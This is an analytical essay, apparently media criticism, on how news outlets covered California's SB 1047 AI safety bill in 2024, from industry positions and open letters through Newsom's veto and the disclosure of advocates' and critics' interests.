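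All three described a conflict between the industry and the Legislature. Tech Brew had written about a divided industry in July, but that framing became common only in the last week of August, after Anthropic and then Elon Musk had supported the bill without much enthusiasm.

### Three reports in eight days

The Journal described the bill's safety-testing and shutdown requirements in its second paragraph. The first person it quoted was Wiener, who complained that some people in technology opposed any regulation. PYMNTS's summary of the article, *AI Sector Takes Aim at California Safety Bill*, includes an opposing quotation from Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, who predicted a "chilling effect on innovation". According to PYMNTS, the Journal also said the bill covered OpenAI's GPT-4. That claim is almost certainly wrong, because the computing power used to train GPT-4 was well below the bill's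 threshold.

CalMatters, in a report The Markup also ran, quoted letters from Meta, Google and Y Combinator before quoting anyone else. But the first person it interviewed was a supporter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI and accused the company of breaking its own safety rules. The report listed the bill's main provisions, including CalCompute, in bullet points and spent about a third of its length on the whistleblower protections. CalMatters noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about those protections in their long letters to lawmakers about the bill. It also quoted Y Combinator's sentence about jail and explained that the claim came from a perjury penalty for lying about a model's design or testing.

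The New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted, focused more on people. About halfway down, a short paragraph describes the bill's safety tests for the most expensive models and a new state agency to oversee them. Dan Hendrycks and Wiener speak in favor of the bill around the middle, and the last three people quoted are all critics. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warns that the bill would leave a few corporations in control of a superintelligence. The article ends with Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, comparing AI to a kitchen knife that nobody should fit with an off switch. It quotes no reply to him, though supporters' case was that future models could be far more dangerous than a knife.

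The Times was the most careful of the three about which models the bill covered. It wrote that a model had to meet both the cost and computing power conditions, while CalMatters wrote that meeting either one was enough.

About a week later, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) surveyed the debate for journalists. It repeated Howard's warning, Thrun's kitchen knife comparison and the account of the bill's origins from the Times article, and took another critic's argument from TechCrunch. CJR also wrongly reported that the bill was headed to the full Senate, when the Assembly still had to vote on it.

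### Did Anthropic support the bill?

Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047, and reporters had trouble summarizing both. In its July 23 letter, labeled "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised support only if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. These included removing the planned regulator and the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers, and sharply limiting the state's power to act before a model had caused harm.

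Axios led with Anthropic's refusal to support the bill, and the Benton Institute preserves its headline in *Leading AI company Anthropic does not support California's AI regulation bill* (2024). CalMatters emphasized the company's conditional support, writing that it "came out in support of the bill if a number of amendments are made". Both accounts are fair, but the Los Angeles Times probably had the best short summary when it wrote that Anthropic "signaled it could support the bill if it was amended".

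The New York Times went further and wrote that Anthropic had surprised observers by opposing the bill in its current form. Anthropic's formal position was "support if amended", though Sacramento also lets companies register as "oppose unless amended". The Times also reported that Anthropic wanted the government to step in only after real harm. But the amendments proposed in Anthropic's letter would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about one, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

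On August 21, after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that the new rules for auditors were ambiguous. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Nearly half of the letter sets out principles for regulating AI whether or not California adopted SB 1047.

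Reports of this letter ranged from support to opposition:

- ThePrint, carrying a Reuters report, quoted the favorable sentence and the doubt together.
- Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) had the company announcing "its support", though with reservations.
- Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that Anthropic "cautiously supported" the bill.
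- techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, a copy of a news report on the Assembly vote, listed Anthropic with OpenAI among the bill's critics.
- KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* mentioned only the July letter, eight days after Anthropic had replaced it.

"Supported" on its own was inaccurate. "Cautiously supported" is defensible, because telling a governor that a bill would probably do more good than harm helps the bill, and everyone in Sacramento would have read Anthropic's letter that way. But quoting "likely outweigh its costs" took no more space and avoided the problem. When Anthropic did endorse a bill the next year, Wiener's successor bill SB 53, it opened its statement with "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53" and criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 attempt.

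### From Congress to Elon Musk

The August 15 letter from eight Democrats in Congress gave political reporters a reason to follow the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it a "rare move", since members of Congress seldom tell a governor what to do with a state bill. The eight wrote before the committee adopted its amendments that day, so some of their objections were out of date almost at once. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo responded to the amendments in an August 19 letter to the Assembly speaker, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). They credited lawmakers with improving the bill but still found "substantial problems", so reporters who kept counting them as opponents were right.

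Nancy Pelosi may have had a family interest in opposing the bill. Wiener was likely to run for her San Francisco seat when she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine. Politico reported this first, and Brice mentioned it in parentheses in Fortune on August 26. KQED did better by letting Pelosi respond on air. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, adding that her position had "nothing to do with elections". The rivalry was worth reporting, but nobody produced evidence that it had affected her view of the bill, and eight other California Democrats had objected to the bill before she did.

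OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21, the same day as Anthropic's second letter. Bloomberg obtained OpenAI's letter and reported it under the headline *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), and Silicon Republic ran a nearly identical headline, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI (2024) did make that prediction, but it mainly argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security. Both headlines presented a dispute about who should regulate AI as the familiar one about innovation.

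Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", which was nearly right. OpenAI named the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state having them rather than arguing that they would work badly. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Brice included Wiener's answer that the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based.

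A day later, two former OpenAI employees attacked the company's position in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely. Business Insider began its own report by saying they were disappointed but not surprised, and reported that they had given the letter to Politico first. Their most useful argument was less dramatic, and rested on two points that reporters could have checked. They wrote that most of the bill's requirements matched promises OpenAI had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the company had once threatened to leave Europe over its AI law but then stayed. They also slightly overstated Anthropic's view, quoting it as saying that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" when Anthropic had written "likely presents".

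On August 26, Elon Musk posted that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. The Hill ran the headline *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation*, and Quartz wrote that Musk had "thrown his support behind" the bill. Both articles included his post, so people who read past the headline could see how hedged it was. The Hill also mentioned xAI, Musk's AI company, which the bill might eventually have covered.

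Musk's support was news mostly because it was unexpected. He had called Wiener an "utter scumbag", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), and Wiener told KQED that he was no fan of Musk either. Supporters valued the endorsement for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, explained that opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats", which was hard to do with Musk on its side.

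### Was it a "civil war"?

The phrase "civil war", which some people now use for the fight, seems to have come later. Wiener's reference to the Jets and Sharks in July was the closest anyone came to it, and August's headlines and opening sentences were milder. Axios published *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) on August 28, the day of the Assembly vote. Quartz wrote that the bill had "divided Silicon Valley", and The Hill wrote that it had divided "large technology companies, startups and researchers". The Washington Examiner's *What to know about regulation bill splitting California tech community* incorrectly said that developers would have to publish their full safety protocols. The bill required them to publish only a redacted copy.

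The story of a divided Silicon Valley appealed to political reporters partly because such a fight was unusual for Sacramento. Most big disputes there set labor against business, but *California AI Legislation*, a 2024 news report, described the fight over AI regulation as mostly "intra-tech".

The table shows where the best-known participants stood by the end of August.

| | For, or leaning that way | Against |
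|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic (leaning), Elon Musk of xAI | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Investors | None prominent in the coverage | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ron Conway |
| Business groups | None prominent in the coverage | U.S. and California Chambers of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Software & Information Industry Association, Consumer Technology Association |
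| Open-source organizations | None prominent in the coverage | Mozilla, Hugging Face, AI Alliance |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |

Microsoft told KQED that it had no position, though it would prefer a federal law. Brice found some support among startups, including from Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

Only the researchers were evenly split. Companies, investors and trade groups mostly opposed the bill, and a Senate analysis that Pluribus News cited listed more than three opponents for every supporter. The phrase "divided the tech world" is accurate if the tech world includes university professors, but it is misleading as a description of the industry because it gives one hedged letter from Anthropic and one hedged post from Musk as much weight as the much broader opposition. The Journal's headline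 about AI companies fighting to stop the bill described the industry more accurately.

Legislators backed the bill by at least three to one in every floor vote. Their divisions had more to do with party than with technology. In the Senate Appropriations Committee in May, five Democrats voted yes and two Republicans didn't vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly Appropriations Committee also divided along party lines, KQED reported in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

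The politicians reporters quoted against the bill in August were Pelosi, Lofgren, Ro Khanna and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. All four were Bay Area Democrats, and none had a vote on it. Their opposition was news because Newsom might listen to them, but few reports mentioned that most Democrats who did have a vote disagreed with them.

### Critics who belonged to neither side

Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, fit neither side of the dispute. In a CalMatters report that KQED ran in September, she said SB 1047 had received "the most noise for God knows what reason" and argued that lawmakers had worried too much about existential risk and too little about discrimination. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination, and to set standards for technology that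 government contractors use.

Assembly Bill 2930 was a good example of Hanna's point. It would have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, as did nearly 100 companies in other industries, including Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after a Senate committee cut it back to employment. The bill got much less attention than SB 1047, even though it set lawmakers against a large part of American business over AI that companies were already using.

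Not everyone with such concerns opposed SB 1047, but a story about two camps in Silicon Valley left little room for people like Samantha Gordon and Gabriel Weil. Gordon, of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the discrimination bill, saw "gaping holes" in California's rules but considered the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Weil, a law professor at Touro University whom CJR mentioned near the end of its survey, thought SB 1047 too weak because he wanted AI companies to pay for harms they could not have foreseen.

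The focus on a divided Silicon Valley also crowded out the bill's contents. Brice's August 26 report usefully explains what the bill would do, but puts the penalties at up to $50,000 for a first violation and another $100,000 for later ones. Those sums applied to auditors and the operators of computing clusters. A developer could have faced a penalty of $10 million or more. Reporters following Pelosi and OpenAI that week had little reason to catch the mistake.

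### Funding, investments and lobbyists

Reporters described supporters' interests mainly through effective altruism, and opponents' interests mainly through lobbying. Few articles did both.

The New York Times described the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, as a think tank "with ties to effective altruism", an accurate and relevant detail. But the same article introduced Ng and Li, two of the bill's best-known critics, only as former Google executives and Stanford professors, without mentioning that Ng ran an investment fund or that Li had an AI startup. It did disclose other opponents' interests, identifying Lauren Wagner as an investor and LeCun as Meta's chief scientist.

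Before the Assembly vote, KQED mentioned that Ng was managing general partner of an AI investment fund. When it quoted him again after the vote, it left out the fund and described him only as "the Stanford professor and former Google executive".

Ghaffary ended her report by noting that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. She didn't mention the sponsors' lobbying or who paid for it, though one sponsor was the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The fullest account of the opponents' influence came after the veto, in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, which reported that they had hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom, and that the investor Ron Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener in the past.

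Readers had to rely on an opponent of the bill to learn about its supporters' funding. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an opinion article for the news site Pirate Wires, Ball reported that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. While working on the bill, Hendrycks had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if it passed. After Pirate Wires reported on his stake, he announced that he would give it up. His stake was a conflict of interest, and the news reports that quoted him as a disinterested expert should have mentioned it.

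Dean Ball's larger theory is weaker. He traced Wiener's position partly to Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to groups that campaign for more housing, a cause Wiener had championed for years. One of those groups had sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. But a grant to a housing group is poor evidence about a senator's views on AI, and the simpler explanation is that Wiener found the safety argument convincing. Ball also left out the other two sponsors. One of them, Economic Security Project Action, had contributed the idea for CalCompute, and Astral Codex Ten described it as a "generic progressive nonprofit" from outside the movement.

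### Editorials and opinion articles

The Los Angeles Times editorial board backed the bill on August 22. *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate technology companies, and that a California law could serve as a backstop until federal rules replaced it. The board summarized the opponents' liability argument but did not mention the $100 million threshold. It also wrote that the bill would create CalCompute, although by then the text called only for a plan. The opponents were more accurate on this point. A letter from eight groups, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, complained that lawmakers had reduced the CalCompute cluster to "a mere feasibility study".

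On September 19, the paper's opinion pages ran a more reluctant endorsement by Lin (2024), a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford. He granted that the industry's objections were "not frivolous" and that the bill probably needed further amendment. He still wanted Newsom to sign it, because a veto would signal that no regulation was acceptable until after a catastrophe. This is a respectable argument for imperfect laws in general, but it would support almost any AI bill that reached the governor's desk. On the other side, Time's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), an opinion article published the day after the Assembly vote, called enactment "a grave mistake".

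Nine days after Fortune ran Li's article against the bill, it published one in favor by another famous researcher, Yoshua Bengio (2024). He compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food, whose makers are not allowed to "grade their own homework", and argued that legal duties would put competing companies on equal terms. Unlike Li, Bengio gave the cost threshold where readers needed it. But he overstated its effect when he wrote that it "ensures" the bill would not hamper innovation at startups, because a startup that relied on a large company's open model could still have lost that model. Together, the two articles would have given Fortune's readers a decent account of the dispute, but anyone who read only one got an expert's confident argument without a correction of its errors.

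Investors gave their views in Wagner's article for The Information and on their own websites. The bill's sponsors also used guest columns. In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi wrote that it "could not be more wrong" to see the bill as a contest between innovation and regulation, or between big technology companies and slow government. A few paragraphs later he described the opponents as "tech zealots" who dreamed of machines replacing humans, which made the quarrel the focus again.

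CalMatters had reported on August 12 that Encode Justice was a sponsor of the bill, but it introduced Gandhi only as a vice president of the group.

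## September 2024: how the open letters were covered

After the Legislature passed SB 1047, supporters and opponents had a month to persuade Governor Newsom to sign or veto it. Both sides published open letters, as four professors had already done in August while the bill was still in the Assembly.

| Letter from | Public by | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four professors | August 7 | 4 | Support the bill |
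| AI company employees, current and former | September 9 | At least 113 | Sign it |
| An actors' union and women's groups | September 12 | Organizations | Sign it |
| Professors, startup founders and others | September 16 | 228 entries, some of them duplicates | Veto it |
| Entertainers | September 24 | More than 125 | Sign it |

### The four professors

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell gave their letter to TIME first. *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024) reported it on August 7, the day after Fortune ran Fei-Fei Li's article against the bill. The headline called the four "renowned" without naming them.

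*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it had no licensing system and let companies assess their own risks. It also gave five reasons why the bill would not drive startups out of California. TIME reported three of these, stated a fourth as fact (that the bill would apply to any company operating in the state), and left out only the prediction that safety checks would raise public confidence in AI.

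TIME also included facts the professors had left out. They had mentioned only the $100 million threshold, but TIME explained that a model had to pass a computing threshold too. It reported that a developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside its control. Unlike Fortune, it disclosed Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's startup.

TIME made two unfortunate cuts to the professors' letter. The professors had written that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but that they could say confidently that the risks justified safety tests. TIME quoted only the second half of the sentence, which made them sound surer than they were. It also left out their point that the bill would not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. Liability was the opponents' best issue. Lessig, one of the signatories, was a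 Harvard law professor, but the comment he emailed to TIME was about California's chance to be a "national first-mover".

In TIME, Pillay and Booth spent a long paragraph on the professors' credentials, including Russell's textbook and Bengio and Hinton's Turing Awards. That seems fair, since the professors were asking lawmakers to trust their judgment about how likely a disaster was. Their credentials were less useful as support for their claim that Europe and China already had stricter rules, which TIME repeated without comparing the laws. Computing, a British trade site, followed TIME's report and also led with the signatories, "four distinguished professors of AI and law".

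### "AI workers" and their bosses

Two outlets covered the employee letter on the day it came out, Monday, September 9. The San Francisco Standard ran an article by Garrison Lovely, who had been covering the bill for The Nation and The American Prospect, under a headline about dozens of AI workers turning against their bosses. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) was labeled "Exclusive". The Standard counted at least 113 signatories and Axios about 120.

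The Standard counted the signatories who were defying an employer, which neither total shows. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* quoted the result: 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. That is about a third of the list. The others included former employees, people who signed anonymously and staff of companies that had not opposed the bill, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. Including those two, at least 39 signatories were current employees, but neither Axios nor Tech.co gave a full count.

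The Standard's "dozens" was therefore accurate. Tech.co's opening sentence said more than a hundred workers were going up against their employers, which was wrong by the figures in the same article. Digital Watch's *California’s AI bill gains industry support* was also wrong, because the companies employing those 37 people still opposed the bill. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were no more careful. Their statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among the supporters without mentioning that many had left.

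Axios did not mention the anonymous signatories. Tech.co did, but it didn't say how many there were, which matters because readers can't check an anonymous signature. As a possible reason for their caution, Tech.co noted that OpenAI had once made departing employees choose between their vested shares and the freedom to criticize the company, a policy it softened after a public outcry. Axios opened its explanation of SB 1047 with the whistleblower protections, and the anonymity was evidence for that part of the bill, since it showed that some people would endorse SB 1047 only if their employer didn't find out.

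The letter's most useful claim was that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Opponents had argued all summer that developers couldn't predict what their models might do, but some of the signatories built those models. Axios quoted the claim, then gave OpenAI's view that the bill would slow innovation, which doesn't answer it. It would have been better to ask OpenAI whether the 15 of its employees who signed were wrong about the tests.

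Axios also gave one sentence to another letter, from the week before, in which Lessig and other academics called the bill a "solid step forward" but admitted that it did not address every risk.

Axios named Hinton first among the signatories, though he no longer worked at Google and had already signed the August letter. Hinton then shared the Standard's article on X, Meta's Yann LeCun objected, and VentureBeat wrote up the quarrel. Lovely, in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, called this probably the most "fun and rewarding" part of the period. The quarrel brought the letter more attention, but the focus was on an argument between two famous researchers who had disagreed about AI risk for years.

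A later employee statement would have been harder to present as a revolt because its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement, which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

### The actors' union and the women's groups

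The National Organization for Women and SAG-AFTRA, the union representing film and television actors, each wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. The Verge reported the letters first, in another article by Lovely. The article's headline named both organizations.

Reporters had some reason to treat SAG-AFTRA's letter as a labor story. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, wrote that the union sounded mainly worried about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and willing to back almost any anti-AI bill. The entertainers who wrote two weeks later tried to prevent that reading.

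Lovely wrote much of this coverage. Lovely's own list of articles includes the Standard's article on the employees and both of The Verge's articles on Hollywood. Lovely also published opinion articles that favored the bill. Lovely's reporting was often better than other people's, and the count of 37 is the most informative number anyone published about the employee letter. But to find out how many academics or engineers opposed the bill, an editor would have needed to assign another reporter.

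### "Not about protecting artists"

On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers asked Newsom to sign the bill. By the time of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 signatories. The Los Angeles Times began its headline, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), with three of the best-known names.

The entertainers thanked Newsom for two bills he had signed the week before, which gave performers more control over digital copies of themselves. The Daily Dot quoted the line in which they contrasted SB 1047 with those bills: "This bill is not about protecting artists, it's about protecting everyone." The Los Angeles Times quoted only the second half, right after saying that many people in Hollywood worried about AI and jobs, and that actors and writers had gone on strike in 2023 partly over how studios would use the technology.

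That background was accurate, and a Los Angeles paper could hardly leave out the strikes. The article had also opened with the bill's purpose of preventing catastrophes. But the entertainers had anticipated the labor explanation and explicitly rejected it. The paper cut that rejection and offered the labor explanation itself, so readers could easily have concluded that actors were protecting their jobs again.

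AceShowbiz's *Hollywood A-Listers Urge Gavin Newsom to Regulate AI Hazards With SB 1047* said that the stars wanted to regulate how AI was used "within the industry", which is close to the opposite of what they had written. *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024), from the trade publication MLex, was better. It mentioned no celebrities in its headline and explained in its first sentence that developers of advanced models would need safety measures.

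The Los Angeles Times and MLex both incorrectly wrote that under the bill the state could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". Whether a developer controlled a model affected its duty to be able to shut the model down, but not its liability.

After the veto, Dean Ball, the critic who had helped write the fairest of the polls, reasonably questioned what actors knew about the subject. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he wrote that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited the actors, and that some of them dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk but supported the bill because they disliked AI. Ball opposed the bill and named no one. But reporters could have asked about the sponsor's role, and the Los Angeles Times article doesn't mention Encode Justice.

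The entertainers cited warnings about AI from "leading engineers, academics and policymakers" rather than claiming to be experts themselves. The rest of their case was political. "We voted for you," they told Newsom, and asked him to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". The Los Angeles Times quoted this and noted that Mark Ruffalo had campaigned for Newsom during the 2021 recall. That was probably more relevant to the governor's decision than an actor's knowledge of biological weapons.

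### The letter asking for a veto

The opponents' letter got much less attention. *Open Letter*, a website that collected signatures through a public form, had 228 entries when it was last updated in mid-September. (The page dates that update to 2023, before the bill existed.) At least four people appear twice, so at most 224 people had signed, still nearly twice as many as signed the employee letter.

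The first three signatories, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were Berkeley computer scientists. Many of the others ran startups. The list also included three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm, a director of the Chamber of Progress, and LeCun, who signed as a New York University professor and didn't mention his job at Meta. Five people gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer, compared with 37 on the other side. The comparison isn't quite fair, because employees who agreed with their company had less reason to sign anything.

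The letter was weak. In a few short paragraphs, it predicted that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "chilling effect" on investment and small business, but it cited none of the bill's provisions. Some of the comments signatories left for Newsom were better. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the duty of "reasonable care" would keep safety practices as they were, because company lawyers would find it safest to copy other companies. His argument had some basis in the factors a court would have weighed, and it deserved a news article more than the letter's prediction about innovation did.

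In one of the poorer comments, Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Moving the offices would not have been enough to escape the bill, but Tech.co wrongly reported that it applied only to developers based in California.

Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters against the bill. Neither Axios nor the Los Angeles Times mentioned these letters, or any academic opponent, in its report on a supporters' letter. Readers of either article would have thought that the dispute set scientists against companies and politicians. The Los Angeles Times did mention a rock song against the bill, made with AI by the Chamber of Progress, which included the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

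Editors had some defensible reasons for passing over the veto letter. Stoica and LeCun had opposed the bill publicly for weeks, and anyone could sign the letter. The press didn't usually ignore opponents' letters. In June, Y Combinator's letter had produced headlines such as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. But Y Combinator was famous and had a head of public policy to promote its letter, and the Berkeley professors probably had no one in that role.

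### Fame or expertise?

Four reports on the supporters' letters can be compared on the facts a reader would have needed.

| Report | Names a specific catastrophe | Gives the $100 million threshold | Mentions an academic opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME on the professors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios on the employees | Yes | No | No |
| Tech.co on the employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Los Angeles Times on the entertainers | No | No | No |

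The article about the letter with the most famous signatories explained the least. But four articles can't establish a pattern, and TIME gave the argument the most space because the professors had written the longest argument. Fame clearly mattered for the headlines, but it can't be the whole explanation, since hardly anyone had heard of the 37 employees, who made news because they disagreed with their bosses. Expertise alone did little for the Berkeley professors, who were about as well qualified as the supporters' experts to judge how the bill would affect open models.

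Reporters rarely asked what the letters changed. The professors had warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and eight days later a committee weakened the bill. The whistleblower protections they had praised survived, but there is no evidence that their letter was the reason. Only Anthropic's July letter, which proposed specific amendments, visibly affected the bill's text.

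By September lawmakers could no longer amend the bill, leaving only Newsom's decision to influence. The Los Angeles Times asked the governor's office about it, and a spokesman said Newsom would evaluate the bill "on its merits". Newsom had been franker with the paper a week earlier, calling SB 1047 one of those bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

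## September 29: how the veto was reported

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, the day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that cost and computing power were a poor guide to danger because "smaller, specialized models" might be at least as dangerous as large ones. A law that covered only the most expensive models could therefore, in his view, give the public a "false sense of security". He complained that the bill didn't take into account how an AI system was used, and that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He also thought the bill wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

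In much of the rest of the veto message, Newsom sided with the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He disagreed with the view that the state had no role in national security risks, which had been OpenAI's main argument against the bill. He mentioned harm to innovation only briefly, and didn't mention jail, open-source AI or the burden on startups, which opponents had brought up all summer.

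Newsom was right that the bill left out cheaper models, however dangerous they might be. His complaint about "basic functions" is harder to reconcile with the text. The safety duties would have fallen on the company that trained a model, not on a business that used it to answer customers' emails. The developer's duties didn't depend on how the model was used, because the same model could answer emails for one customer and help another build a weapon.

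### What Newsom announced the same day

In the California Governor's Office press release *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Newsom named three people who would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li; Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The release called Li the "godmother of AI" and gave her Stanford title, but did not mention her startup or her campaign against the bill Newsom had just vetoed.

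Reporters supplied some of this information. The Associated Press noted in a short sentence that Li had opposed the bill. Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) also mentioned that Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, which Fortune hadn't told readers of her August opinion article. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* repeated the "godmother" label but mentioned neither the startup nor her opposition.

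Teri Olle, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, told Politico it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of safety rules, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI, and that if a startup was a conflict of interest, so was the participation of large technology companies. Her point about consistency was fair, but it better supports disclosing everyone's interests than leaving hers out. Olle's prediction was wrong. The California Governor's Office (2025) published the group's final report the following June, and Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, built on it.

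On the Sunday he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. SB 1047 was meant to prevent some of the same dangers. The Associated Press, NPR and the Los Angeles Times didn't mention SB 896 in their reports.

According to the press release, Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days. Many outlets repeated the number, although the release lists 18. These laws cover subjects such as election deepfakes, digital copies of performers, the disclosure of training data and health insurers' use of AI. None of them requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks.

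### Headlines and openings

The Los Angeles Times and NPR ran nearly identical headlines that differed on the industry's position. The Los Angeles Times published *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, while NPR's report appeared on MPR News as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*. The Los Angeles Times was closer to the truth, since most of the industry had opposed the bill. The trade site SiliconANGLE was more exact than either, reporting in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) that Newsom had sided with "most though not all of Silicon Valley" and several leading Democrats.

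In other headlines, Axios and Fortune called the bill "controversial". Bloomberg's *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (2024) called it "contentious", as did West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the same report. Fortune's headline added that the tech industry considered the bill an "innovation killer", so readers saw the opponents' argument before learning what the bill did.

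A few articles presented big tech as a winner. ITPro's *California's AI bill is dead in the water* said big tech could "breathe a sigh of relief". The socialist magazine Jacobin ran an opinion article titled *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Politico's article, by Jeremy White and Lara Korte, had two headlines. One was *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. The other blamed "California politics" for killing the bill; the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group quoted in the article, recorded it in *Politico* (2024). The second headline fits the article better because White and Korte gave House Democrats a large part in the bill's defeat.

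The Associated Press expressed its judgment in the text, but not the headline, of the report that ABC News ran as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

| Report | Who won or lost | Who said so | Newsom's reasons in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, on ABC News | Efforts to regulate AI lost; big tech companies and AI developers won | The reporter | Ignores how AI is used; rigid rules could hurt the industry |
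| Politico | California lost its chance to set a national standard | The reporters | None from the veto message |
| ITPro | Big tech "dodges a bullet" | The reporter | Covers only large models; ignores use; lacks evidence |
| Jacobin | Big Tech beat democracy | The opinion writer | None in the opening |
| Los Angeles Times | Oversight of large corporations lost | Wiener | Covers only large models; ignores use |
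| NPR, on MPR News | Oversight of large corporations lost | Wiener | Covers only large models; onerous for companies |
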